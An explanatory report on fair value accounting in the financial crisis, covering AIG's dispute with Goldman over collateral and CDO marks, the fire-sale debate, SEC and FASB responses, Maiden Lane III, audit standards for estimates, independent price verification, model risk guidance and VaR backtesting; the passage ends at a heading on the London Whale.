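The *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010), another document from the inquiry, summarizes a recorded call from three days later in which Andrew Forster, a senior AIG Financial Products executive, called Goldman's prices ridiculous but also said that the true value could be anywhere from 80 to 95. The lack of a market price was a real obstacle to valuing the swaps, but Forster also saw it as an advantage: "We can't mark any of our positions, and obviously that's what saves us." He did not want to buy any of the bonds at 90, because a purchase would give accountants a price to apply to the rest.

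Goldman reduced its demand to $1.2 billion after realizing it should have used the midpoint between buying and selling prices. In August AIG paid $450 million under a letter that left the dispute open. By November Goldman wanted another $2.8 billion, and AIG staff drew up a comparison of marks. These are four of the CDOs in it, priced per 100 of face value.

| CDO | Goldman | Another dealer | AIG's model |
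|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Funding | 70 | 85 (Merrill Lynch) | 99.81 |
| Ischus II | 55 | 90 (Credit Suisse) | 99.92 |
| Altius II | 87.5 | 85 (Credit Suisse) | 100 |
| Sherwood Funding | 60 | 90 (Morgan Stanley) | 100 |

Goldman's marks were usually the lowest, sometimes by 30 points or more. Its critics saw a motive for the low marks. Bill Brown, a Duke University law professor who had worked at both Goldman and AIG, said in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Quiet conflict with Goldman helped push AIG to precipice* (2010) that Goldman could have an incentive to demand more money. Goldman replied that its marks reflected market prices and that it had repeatedly tried to agree with AIG on a way to get third-party values. Elsewhere it described its marks as more conservative than other institutions' marks.

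The other dealers' marks were not firm evidence either. Merrill's figures in August were estimates, not offers to trade. In November Forster noticed that Merrill was basing its collateral demands on lower prices than the valuations it sent AIG. For one class of CDO, the prices behind the demands averaged 80.57, while the valuations averaged 90. Société Générale had taken many of its prices from Goldman, so its demand for $1.7 billion was only partly independent support for Goldman's view.

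Even so, AIG's model was 10 to 15 points above the higher dealer mark on every CDO in the table. Forster calculated that Goldman's call would come to about $1.5 billion using the prices Merrill used for collateral, or $1.66 billion using an average from four other dealers. Either figure was roughly half of what Goldman was asking for, but more than three times what AIG had paid. Goldman may well have marked the CDOs too low, but AIG's values were hard to defend without assuming that every other dealer had done the same.

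Cassano had evidence that market indicators were unreliable. On the last trading day of November, one ABX index rose 22 percent in the morning and closed up only 1 percent, on trades of no more than $100 million. Such swings are a good reason to doubt any single price, but they don't justify a valuation higher than all the market prices.

The dispute influenced AIG's accounts. After PwC learned of Goldman's first collateral call, it reviewed the valuation losses, and in early November AIG Financial Products raised its third-quarter loss from $45 million to about $350 million. At the November 29 meeting, PwC's lead partner called the collateral demands a major data point. The notes also record an estimate that adopting Goldman's values could cost $5 billion for the quarter. Sullivan replied that this would eliminate the quarter's profits. Six days later AIG gave investors the figure of $1.5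 billion.

### Why collateral calls forced the question

AIG could publish its own estimate over Goldman's objections. It could not dismiss a demand for cash as easily, because the contract gave Goldman a say in the price. If AIG disputed a mark, the two sides could ask other dealers for quotes, but Friedman noted that AIG would have to accept Goldman's marks if no dealer would give a quote. The lack of a market, which had let AIG use its own model for accounting, therefore favored Goldman in a dispute over collateral.

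Counterparties got collateral from AIG only when they persisted. At the end of 2007 Goldman held 89 percent of the $2.7 billion that AIG had posted, although it had bought only 27 percent of the protection. Société Générale had dropped one demand after AIG said it would dispute the demand. Cassano told investors that some counterparties went away when AIG disagreed with their numbers. In late November AIG paid Goldman another $1.55 billion, and a week later Cassano asked for it back. Goldman refused and kept raising its demands. Meanwhile, it bought insurance against an AIG default, and that coverage reached $3.2 billion in May 2008.

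By the middle of 2008 the other banks were making large demands too.

| 2008 | Collateral demanded, $ billion | Collateral posted, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 15.8 | 13.2 |
| August 31 | 22.2 | 17.5 |
| September 12 | 23.4 | 18.9 |
| September 15 | 32.0 | 19.6 |

The jump in the last row followed September 15, when the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled counterparties to more collateral. AIG had more than $1 trillion in assets, but its regulated insurance subsidiaries held most of the cash and could not freely pass it to the parent company. According to the Commission's chapter *September 2008*, AIG was also losing access to short-term loans and paying out cash in a separate securities lending business. The swaps were therefore a major cause of AIG's crisis, but not the only one. On September 16 the Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion loan.

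AIG's collateral payments were not realized outcomes, because AIG would have got the money back if prices had recovered. The New York Fed later sold most of the underlying CDOs for more than it had paid for them. But each payment made the disagreement expensive for AIG, and the footnotes in its accounts had not.

### Merrill Lynch and Credit Suisse

When AIG cut back on insuring subprime CDOs, the banks that created them kept more of the super senior layers themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission names Citigroup and Merrill Lynch among the leading promoters of these CDOs. HousingWire, citing the Commission's findings, reported that Merrill built up $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities, that the amount startled its chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, and that Merrill did not disclose it to analysts and investors.

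In early October 2007 Merrill estimated that it would write down its CDOs and subprime holdings by about $4.5 billion. Less than three weeks later, after reviewing its assumptions, it reported a write-down of $7.9 billion. At the end of June 2008 it valued a group of CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion at $11.1 billion. In July it agreed to sell them to the investment firm Lone Star for $6.7 billion, about 22 cents on the dollar.

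The sale gave Merrill a price for a large block of these assets, which AIG never had. But that price was an imperfect test of fair value, because Merrill was under pressure to sell and lent the buyer about three-quarters of the money. There is also reason for caution about the marks of 90 or 95 that Merrill sent to AIG in late 2007, since Merrill owned many similar securities and had its own interest in a high price.

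Traders at Credit Suisse changed values on purpose. In 2012 the SEC charged four former employees with overstating the prices of more than $3 billion of subprime bonds in late 2007 and early 2008. According to the SEC, they ignored market information about falling prices and chose values to meet daily and monthly profit targets. Credit Suisse discovered the problem in February 2008, after announcing its 2007 results, and wrote down its positions by $2.65 billion. Kareem Serageldin, its former global head of structured credit trading, pleaded guilty and received a 30-month prison sentence in 2013.

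### Four kinds of failure

These cases involve four different failures, and a published total can look the same in all of them.

| Failure | Example | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | AIG used generic spreads in place of prices for the bonds in its pools | Prices for the actual bonds, which more than doubled the gross loss for the same date |
| Undisclosed adjustment | AIG deducted $3.6 billion for negative basis without giving the amount | A breakdown of the estimate, published ten weeks later |
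| Rejected outside evidence | AIG kept values near 100 when dealers' marks were between 55 and 90 | Demands for cash from counterparties that would not give way |
| Dishonest mark | Credit Suisse traders set prices to reach profit targets | A comparison of the traders' marks with market information |

Only a dishonest mark requires an intention to mislead, which is much harder to prove than an error in a model. A wrong assumption can be honest, an undisclosed adjustment can be correct, and rejecting a counterparty's price can be reasonable because the counterparty may gain from a low value. Banks had also designed many CDOs to satisfy the rating agencies' models, but that was a fault in the securities themselves and would have remained even if every owner had valued them honestly.

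## Were the models wrong, or the market prices?

AIG's model valued CDOs at close to 100 when dealers' marks were between 55 and 90. That gap is an error in the model only if the dealers' prices were a sound standard, and in 2008 many bankers and politicians thought they were not. They argued that panic had pushed prices far below what the securities would eventually pay. They also blamed accounting rules for deepening the crisis by making banks report losses based on those prices.

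### How a real price can mislead

The argument begins with a shortage of buyers. Investors normally buy when a security becomes cheap compared with the cash it should pay, which holds the price up. In a crisis these investors may be unable to borrow, so an owner who needs cash at once has to accept a much lower price.

Fair value accounting then requires banks that have sold nothing to use the low price in their accounts. They report losses, which reduce their capital, the amount by which their assets exceed their debts. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital, so some of these banks must sell assets too. Their sales lower prices again and cause losses at other banks.

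Borrowing magnifies each step. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of securities, owes $90 million and must keep capital of at least 8 percent of its assets. A 5 percent fall in prices cuts its capital from $10 million to $5 million, or 5.3 percent of assets. To get back to 8 percent by selling securities to repay debt, it must sell $32.5 million of them, leaving $62.5 million. If those sales lower the price by another 3 percent, it has to sell about $21.6 million more. A bank that recorded the same securities at cost would still report capital of $10 million and would not have to sell any.

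In *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, Laux and Leuz (2009) call this link through capital rules the most plausible way for fair value to worsen a crisis. They also describe a way this can happen without capital rules. Managers whose bonuses depend on short-term earnings may sell an asset early for less than they think it is worth, because they expect other owners to sell and push the price even lower.

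Each sale in this sequence is genuine, but its price may depend more on how badly the seller needed cash than on how much the borrowers will repay.

### Were crisis prices too low?

Investors' groups defended the prices. The Council of Institutional Investors (2008), an association of pension funds, sent the SEC a paper it had commissioned from Stephen Ryan, an accounting professor at New York University. Ryan saw some merit in the objections that losses might reverse, that fair values were hard to estimate and that reported losses could push prices down further, but he thought critics had overstated all three. He found no convincing evidence that fair value accounting had contributed to the crisis. Both sides had something at stake, since banks wanted to report smaller losses than pension funds, as investors, wanted them to disclose.

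The distortion was hard to measure. In April 2008 the Bank of England estimated that the ABX indices overstated losses on home-loan securities by more than 20 percent relative to losses projected from late payments. If panic had caused the difference, prices should have recovered as the panic passed. Laux and Leuz point out that the indices kept falling and were still well below their April 2008 level in October 2009, after share prices had risen more than 30 percent from their lows.

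They also cite two studies that found prices in credit markets consistent with share prices. One concluded that the fall corrected prices that had been too high. However, both used the stock market as their standard, and shares may have been mispriced too.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a distortion. Suppose investors expect a security to pay 60 in four years. It is worth 44 to a buyer who wants a return of 8 percent a year and 29 to one who wants 20 percent. If frightened but willing buyers all want 20 percent, the fair value is 29, even if the forecast of 60 proves right. Under the accounting definition, only a price below 29 from a forced sale would not count as fair value.

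### The SEC staff study

The bank rescue law of October 3, 2008 gave the SEC 90 days to study fair value accounting and the power to suspend it. SEC staff delivered a 211-page report on December 30. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the staff reviewed 50 financial institutions and three years of data from 22 failed banks. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) summarized the main figures for the institutions in the sample:

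| Share of the balance sheet | Percent |
|---|---|
| Assets at fair value | 45 |
| Assets whose changes in fair value affected income | 25 |
| Liabilities at fair value | 15 |

The SEC's *Congressionally-Mandated Study Says Improve, Do Not Suspend, Fair Value Accounting Standards* (2008) reported that fair value accounting "did not appear to play a meaningful role" in that year's bank failures. The staff blamed credit losses, doubts about asset quality and, in some cases, a loss of confidence among lenders and investors. They recommended more guidance on inactive markets. National Mortgage News' *SEC Weighs In on Accounting Concern Linked to MBS* reported that the Independent Community Bankers of America was disappointed that the staff had not recommended suspending fair value accounting.

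The finding is convincing for ordinary banks because their main assets were loans, which they usually carried at cost. Laux and Leuz looked at 31 bank holding companies that failed between January 2007 and July 2009. Loans made up about three-quarters of their balance sheets, and trading assets played almost no part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, later reached a similar conclusion about bank failures from 2007 to 2011.

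The study is less conclusive about the large investment banks. The staff described the collapses of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch as a run, in which other firms cut their exposure. But reported losses might have helped start the run. Laux and Leuz reply that lenders already knew about these banks' mortgage holdings and would have worried under any accounting method.

The staff also found that more than 90 percent of investments at fair value relied on observable inputs. This rebuts the complaint that most fair values were guesses, but not the fire-sale argument that the observable prices were themselves too low.

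### How banks avoided the lowest prices

The fire-sale argument also holds only if banks used the distressed prices, but Laux and Leuz found that many did not. Between early 2007 and early 2009, the share of bank holding companies' fair value assets in Level 1 fell from 34 to 19 percent, while the Level 3 share rose from about 9 to 13 percent. Citigroup moved $53 billion into Level 3 between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008. Even before the crisis, banks had seldom valued mortgage-related securities at Level 1 prices.

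Banks could also keep a loss on a security out of income by calling it temporary, if they intended to hold the security until its price recovered and were able to. At the end of 2008 Citigroup had $19 billion of unrealized losses on securities outside its trading book and had recognized only $2.8 billion as more than temporary. Temporary losses on debt securities did not reduce regulatory capital either, which breaks the chain in the example above.

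Outsiders mostly valued banks' assets lower than the banks did, which suggests that accounting rules had not forced the banks to write them down too far. Laux and Leuz compared the loan losses implied by the 2008 accounts of the four largest US bank holding companies with four outside estimates. Even the lowest outside estimate was at least 45 percent above each bank's own figure, and several were three times as high. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on market prices, although some of the outside estimates used deliberately severe assumptions.

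Three studies of share prices found that investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at 20 to 30 percent less than a dollar of Level 1 assets. Banks may have overstated their Level 3 assets, but investors may also have been allowing for model error or expecting the banks to sell in a hurry.

Laux and Leuz conclude that fair value accounting probably did not add much to the crisis, but they add that its effect may have been small because banks used it for only part of their balance sheets and regulators ignored many of the losses. One study they cite found that trouble spread between bank shares more often when banks used fair value more, though other changes over the same years could explain that.

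They also distinguish accounting from private contracts that use market prices. AIG's cash drain came from such contracts, so Goldman Sachs could have demanded collateral as the CDOs fell in value even if Congress had abolished fair value accounting.

### The April 2009 guidance

The political campaign continued after the SEC study. On March 12, 2009, a House subcommittee questioned Robert Herz, FASB's chairman. Kanjorski said in *Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski* (2009) that he had previously opposed congressional interference in accounting rules but could no longer deny that the mark-to-market rules made downturns worse. Herz testified that countering such effects was not an accounting standard setter's job (reproduced in IAS Plus, *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market*, 2009). Members gave him three weeks to produce new guidance or face legislation, according to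 Insurance Journal's *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009).

Five days later FASB published its *Proposed FSP on Statement 157 (FSP FAS 157-e)* (2009) in response to complaints that firms were treating the last transaction price as fair value even when it needed a large adjustment. Under the proposal, a firm that judged a market inactive had to presume that any quoted price came from a distressed sale, unless it had evidence of both a normal marketing period and more than one bidder.

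Comments closed on April 1, and the board adopted the guidance the next day, three weeks after the hearing. The final text, reproduced in the IASB's *Request for views on FASB FSPs* (2009), leaves out the presumption.

| Evidence about a sale in an inactive market | March proposal | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sale was orderly | The price may be a relevant input | The firm must consider the price |
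| Sale was forced | The firm cannot use the price without a significant adjustment | The firm gives the price little weight, if any |
| Not enough to tell | The firm treats the sale as distressed | The firm must consider the price, but gives it less weight |

The last row matters most, because outsiders seldom know why a seller sold. Suppose the bank that owns the manufacturer's loan learns that a very similar loan sold for $700,000, but cannot find out how many buyers bid. Under the proposal, it could have ignored that price and used a model value of $914,815. Under the final guidance, it has to take the sale into account. If it gave the sale one-third of the weight, it would report about $843,200. The guidance prescribes no weights, so another bank could defensibly report a different value.

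FASB kept its definition of fair value, even for inactive markets. It told firms to give binding offers more weight than indicative quotes, and required them to describe their inputs and techniques every quarter instead of once a year. An analysis in CFO concluded that FASB had retreated somewhat from its proposal but still left managers considerable flexibility.

A companion rule on impairments gave banks more direct relief. If a bank did not intend to sell a debt security, and probably would not have to, only the part of the fall in price caused by expected missed payments now reduced the bank's income.

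Firms could adopt the guidance early, in their accounts for the first quarter of 2009. Researchers who examined a sample of banks for that quarter did not find the increase in income that many had predicted. One likely reason is that guidance from September and October 2008 already allowed firms to adjust market prices, as Laux and Leuz note.

### Maiden Lane III

The securities behind AIG's swaps offer an unusual test because one buyer bought them during the crisis and held them for years before selling. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up that buyer, a company named Maiden Lane III. GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011) explains that the company bought CDOs from AIG's counterparties, who agreed in return to cancel their swaps. The New York Fed lent the company $24.3 billion, and AIG contributed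 equity.

Maiden Lane III repaid the loan with interest in June 2012 (New York Fed, 2012) and sold its last securities that August. The public's net gain was about $6.6 billion, including $737 million of interest, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Sells Remaining Maiden Lane III Securities* (2012). AIG was entitled to one-third of the remaining profit, which implies roughly another $2.9 billion.

This gain supports part of the fire-sale argument. An owner who could wait received considerably more than the 2008 purchase price, so that price was a poor guide to the cash that followed. But the gain does not prove that the price was wrong in 2008. Buyers then wanted a high return for taking a frightening risk, and an owner who takes such a risk earns that return unless the risk goes badly. The government also spent heavily in the meantime to stabilize the financial system.

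The gain is even weaker evidence for AIG's model, because it is measured from the low price of 2008, and the model's values were close to 100. A comparison in points of face value is more relevant.

| Date | Evidence | Value per 100 of face value |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | AIG's model, four CDOs | 99.81 to 100 |
| November 2007 | Dealers' marks, same four CDOs | 55 to 90 |
| July 2008 | Merrill Lynch's sale of other CDOs to Lone Star | about 22 |
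| Up to August 2012 | Maiden Lane III's sales before the last batch | 56 |

The rows cover different groups of CDOs, so the comparison is rough. The figure of 56 also understates what Maiden Lane III received, because it leaves out the cash the securities paid before they were sold, which is included in the total on the New York Fed's page on AIG. Even so, 56 is far below 100. Prices in 2008 may have been too low and AIG's values in 2007 much too high.

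Maiden Lane III also did not test AIG's forecast that it would eventually pay out very little on the swaps, because the counterparties had canceled the swaps and nobody could observe what AIG would have paid. The 2012 sale prices were buyers' estimates of the cash the securities would still produce. AIG was one of those buyers, and bought back about $7.1 billion of the securities.

### A date and a buyer

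AIG's December 2007 estimate of fair value should be tested against the price at which an independent firm would have taken over the contracts on November 30, 2007, under that day's conditions. Dealers' marks are imperfect evidence of that price, but they are much closer to it than anything Maiden Lane III received.

A bank deciding whether it can afford to hold the same CDOs to maturity instead needs to know how much cash they will pay and whether its own lenders will let it wait. The 2012 results are better evidence for that decision, although few private owners could wait as long as a central bank.

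A realized outcome can therefore test a model only after someone has specified the date and the buyer. "The client accepted the report" likewise needs a date and a particular client. One client may accept an AI-written report on delivery and regret it six months later, while another would have rejected it at once. Even with both specified, human verdicts are noisy.

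## How can auditors and control staff challenge a value that has no market price?

An auditor must decide whether $914,815 is a reasonable value for the loan before knowing whether the manufacturer will repay it, because the bank publishes its accounts within weeks of year-end. The bank's own control staff have even less time, because they check traders' values at least every month.

Auditors of listed US companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* covers accounting estimates, including fair values. Auditors can test the company's process, make their own estimate, examine events after the measurement date, or combine these approaches.

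### Three ways to test one loan

Suppose the bank valued the loan as of December 31 using a default rate of 2 percent and a discount rate of 8 percent. The default rate comes from the bank's own records, so the loan is in Level 3.

The auditor tests the process by examining the bank's method, data and assumptions. The method is sound if a discounted cash flow suits this kind of loan and the bank applied its 8 percent rate to expected cash, not promised cash. To check the data, the auditor reads the contract and verifies that the default records are complete.

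The auditor must also identify the significant assumptions. Under AS 2501, these typically include assumptions where a small change has a large effect on the estimate, that are open to manipulation, or that involve unobservable data. The default rate fits all three, and each extra percentage point lowers the value by about $5,600.

Suppose the records show 10 defaults among 500 business loans, which supports the 2 percent default rate, but 4 defaults among the 80 most recent loans to manufacturers. A default rate of 5 percent would give a value of $898,148. The bank could object that four defaults are weak evidence of a higher rate. If the true rate were 2 percent and the loans defaulted independently, a group of 80 would have four or more defaults about 8 percent of the time.

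For an independent estimate, the auditor chooses some or all of the inputs. Suppose the auditor finds good evidence for default rates of 3 to 6 percent and discount rates of 8 to 9 percent. These rates give a value between $884,404 and $909,259, and the bank's figure is above that range. Under AS 2810, another PCAOB standard, the misstatement is the difference between the bank's figure and the nearest reasonable estimate, which is $5,556. Measured from the middle of the range, it would be about $18,000. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* offers evidence that auditors measure from the nearest end.

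This rule helps the bank when evidence is poor. If the auditor could not rule out a default rate of 2 percent, the range would include the bank's figure and there would be no misstatement. AS 2501 therefore requires auditors to support a range with sufficient evidence and exclude unreasonable outcomes from it.

Later events can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the bank sells the loan for $880,000 at the end of February, before the auditor signs the report. Discounted at 8 percent a year, that price is equivalent to about $868,800 on December 31. The sale is relevant only to the extent that it reflects conditions on that date. The low price may not contradict the bank's value if the manufacturer unexpectedly lost its largest customer in January. But if the customer had publicly given notice in November, buyers in December would have allowed for the loss too, and the bank's value looks too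 high.

| Approach | Evidence | Value on December 31 | Amount below the bank's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the process | Recent defaults among manufacturers | $898,148 | $16,667 |
| Make an independent estimate | The auditor's own inputs | $884,404 to $909,259 | $5,556 to $30,411 |
| Examine later events | February sale, adjusted for time | About $868,800 | About $46,000 |

Few Level 3 loans change hands in the weeks before an auditor signs, so auditors often have to do without a sale.

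### What changed after 2007

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2019) describes three earlier, overlapping standards that auditors followed in 2007, which covered estimates in general (issued in 1988), derivatives (2000) and fair values (2003). PricewaterhouseCoopers was working under them when it reported the material weakness at AIG. The general and fair value standards already allowed the same three approaches but gave less detail about how to use them.

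| Subject | Standards in force in 2007 | AS 2501 today |
|---|---|---|
| Three approaches | Yes | Yes |
| Company's assumptions | Auditor evaluates whether significant ones are reasonable | Auditor must also identify which are significant and judge them singly and in combination |
| Auditor's own estimate | A few general requirements | Auditor needs a reasonable basis for the method and assumptions |
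| Prices from outside services and brokers | No specific direction on judging their reliability | Detailed tests |
| Management bias | Little or no direction specific to estimates | Auditor evaluates bias in single estimates and in all of them together |

The PCAOB adopted the new standard in December 2018, and it took effect for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2020. In some places, the board replaced "corroborate" with "evaluate" or "compare" to discourage auditors from looking only for supporting evidence. A related amendment requires the audit team to discuss how managers could use biased estimates to manipulate the accounts.

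Some commenters objected that more audit work could not improve numbers that were uncertain by nature. The board replied that auditors were responsible only for judging whether the estimate was reasonable and whether managers had biased it, not for limiting the uncertainty. Other commenters thought the board had assumed the worst of managers in its proposal.

The new requirements have had a modest effect so far. In a 2022 review summarized in the Journal of Accountancy, about one-third of audit firms told the PCAOB that the requirements had improved their work, while others reported limited effects. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025) reports that inspectors were still finding auditors who had not identified a company's significant assumptions. The three approaches remain in force, and the recent projects in the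 PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* concern other subjects, including changes to audit firms' quality control rules that take effect on December 15, 2026.

### How auditors use the three approaches

Auditors may choose among the approaches, and most test the company's process. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit fair values and other complex estimates. The auditors overwhelmingly checked management's estimate one element at a time and seldom analyzed it as a whole.

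An auditor who works this way can confirm the contract, the arithmetic and the source of the default rate, yet miss that the bank's lending department has just put the manufacturer on a list of troubled borrowers. The interviewed auditors described cases like this, where an estimate conflicts with the company's other data or with outside conditions. They also relied too heavily on valuation specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

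Griffith and colleagues trace these problems to audit methods, standards and inspections rather than to laziness or bad faith. Checking items one by one works well for an account such as cash, where a bank statement can confirm the balance, and audit firms extended the habit to estimates. The firms' policies and the auditing standards emphasized management's model, and inspectors reviewed audits in a way that reinforced the habit. The interviews took place under the old standards, and a sample of 24 people is too small to show how common each problem was, but the interviews do explain why adding more checks might not lead auditors to form their own view.

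Starting from the company's number can also bias auditors. In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that supports it.

*Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements* (Cannon and Bedard, 2017) examines individual audits of valuations with uncertain, complex assumptions, from the first risk assessment to the final adjustments. Auditors rated the more uncertain values as riskier, and these ratings predicted which clients would have problems. Specialists' procedures found the most problems.

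However, clients seldom changed their accounts. Auditors discussed adjustments more often when they had found problems or were still worried about uncertainty after testing. But only stronger evidence and a wider range of problems explained the adjustments that reduced income. Some of the unadjusted values were probably reasonable, so a low number of adjustments does not by itself mean that auditors gave in. Still, an auditor who doubts a default rate needs evidence to persuade the bank to change it, and such evidence is scarcest for Level 3 assets.

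The two studies' findings about specialists seem to conflict. One explanation for both is that specialists are good at finding faults in the part of a valuation they examine, but the audit team fails to connect those faults with what else it knows about the company.

Even an excellent audit can leave a wide range of possible values. Auditors plan their work around materiality, the size of an error that could change a reasonable investor's decision. In *Extreme estimation uncertainty in fair value estimates*, Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined public companies' reported estimates and found that the uncertainty in values from managers' own models was many times greater than materiality.

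The imaginary bank with $142 million of Level 3 loans and a profit of $30 million shows how this can happen. A common rule of thumb sets materiality at 5 percent of profit before tax, or $1.5 million if the bank's profit is before tax. If the bank's loans resemble the manufacturer's, and default rates of 2 and 10 percent are both plausible for all of them, their total value could differ by about $6.9 million. That is more than four times materiality, and it makes the bank's profit uncertain too. Christensen et al. ask whether regulators expect more assurance than auditors can give about such estimates, though they do not question the worth of audits or fair values. They suggest changing both financial reports and auditing standards.

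### Independent price verification

Besides its outside auditors, a bank needs its own staff to challenge its values throughout the year. In most large banks, a valuation control group does this through independent price verification. Traders may set the daily values of their own positions, but the control group then compares those values with evidence from other sources and corrects any that are too far off. Under the Basel Committee's guidance on prudent valuation, a unit independent of the traders should do this at least once a month.

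Suppose dealers offer to buy a bond at 96 and to sell it at 100. The midpoint is 98, and the control group accepts any value between the two prices. A trader who owns $1 billion of these bonds, at face value, can report them at 99.5 and pass the test, even though this is $15 million above their value at the midpoint. One such value may be an honest judgment. If all the trader's values differ from the midpoint in the trader's favor, the control group has reason to suspect bias, but it will notice the pattern only if it adds up the differences.

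For a Level 3 asset, the group usually verifies the model's inputs because it cannot find a price for the asset. It can compare the default rate on the manufacturer's loan with rates on similar loans, or check whether assets recently sold for more or less than the bank's last values. When it finds no outside evidence, it should report the value as unverified. The same lack of evidence has led to today's disputes over the value of private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies).

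### Consensus pricing services

Banks that hold similar assets can also compare their estimates through a consensus pricing service such as Totem, now part of S&P Global. Each bank submits its values for a set of standard contracts. The service removes outliers and sends the participants the average and spread of the remaining values. Each bank can then see how far its values are from its competitors' without learning which bank submitted which value.

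Suppose a bank values a three-year share option using a volatility of 35 percent, while the average among other banks is 25 percent. The bank's control group then has a good reason to question the trader. The trader might know something the other banks do not, but should be able to explain it.

The average of the values that banks submit can still be wrong, because nobody has to trade at those values and banks that use similar models and data may make the same mistake. A bank may also move its value toward last month's average to avoid standing out. Agreement among ten banks is much stronger evidence if they reached their values independently.

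According to Compliance Week, many managers and auditors in the financial crisis too readily accepted values from outside pricing services, even though the services had used their own models for securities that hardly traded. Auditors now have to check a service's experience with the type of asset, its valuation method and any influence the audited company has over the service. They can do less work on each service's method if several services routinely price the asset, their prices are reasonably close and based mostly on observable inputs, and the asset or something very similar has traded recently. A typical Level 3 asset does not meet these conditions. Broker quotes are generally better evidence if they are recent and binding and come from an independent dealer who trades that type of asset.

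### Valuation reserves

If the control group cannot settle on one value, it may set aside a valuation reserve. This is an amount the bank deducts from the model's result, for example to cover the cost of selling a position or the risk that the model is wrong. The deduction belongs in fair value only if buyers would make it too. A bank cannot lower its reported values just to be cautious, and managers who could raise and lower a reserve at will could move profit from one year to another.

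Supervisors can ask for more caution without changing the reported value. In the European Union, a bank estimates a prudent value, the price at which it is 90 percent confident it could sell. It deducts the difference between fair value and prudent value from its regulatory capital, even when nobody can prove that the fair value is wrong. If the prudent value of the manufacturer's loan is $880,000, the bank still shows $914,815 in its accounts but counts $34,815 less capital, ignoring tax.

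### Effective challenge

Verifying individual prices will not reveal every flaw in a model that hundreds of valuations share, so banks also have teams that validate the models. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out what they expected of these teams in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

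Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need to gain from finding faults, or at least lose nothing by it, and this is easier to arrange if they do not work for the people who built the model. They also need the technical skill to understand the model, and enough authority or support from senior managers to make the developers act on their findings.

The guidance warned banks not to rely on a model's users to challenge its values. A trader whose bonus depends on a position will complain if the model's value is too low, but is less likely to complain if it is too high. Users also tend to ignore parts of a model that do not affect their results.

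On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's results with what later happened. Challengers should have expertise, sufficient independence and the standing to bring about change. The guidance puts less weight on who reports to whom, and its standard for validation is the rigor of the review rather than how the bank organizes its risk management.

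The new guidance has less force and a narrower scope. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. Until specific rules exist, banks must use their existing risk management practices to determine suitable controls for these systems.

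### Backtesting value at risk

Some models produce forecasts that a bank can test every day. Value at risk (VaR), for example, is an estimate that a portfolio's losses should rarely exceed. If the one-day VaR is $10 million at 99 percent confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. In a backtest, staff count the days when the loss exceeded the forecast. Supervisors call these days exceptions.

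An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about one year. Since 1996 the Basel Committee has sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Under the original rules, a bank's capital requirement for market risk was normally its average ten-day VaR times a multiplier of at least 3, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions. The Committee's later rules replace VaR with another risk measure in the capital calculation but keep the VaR backtest and the same zones.

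| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, later Basel rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank with an average ten-day VaR of $20 million needed $60 million of capital in the green zone. With seven exceptions it needed $73 million, and with ten it needed $80 million. A bank that chose a model with low forecasts therefore risked losing part of the reduction in required capital.

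The yellow zone exists because chance affects the count. If exceptions occur independently, an accurate model will have five or more in about 11 percent of years. A model that is exceeded on 2 percent of days, twice as often as it should be, will be in the green zone in about 44 percent of years. An accurate model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more exceptions in a year, so supervisors presume that a model with that many is inaccurate.

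Daily VaR backtests, however, compare the forecast with the change in the portfolio's reported value, which may come from traders' marks. If traders hide a loss by choosing favorable prices, they can also hide an exception.

### The London Whale

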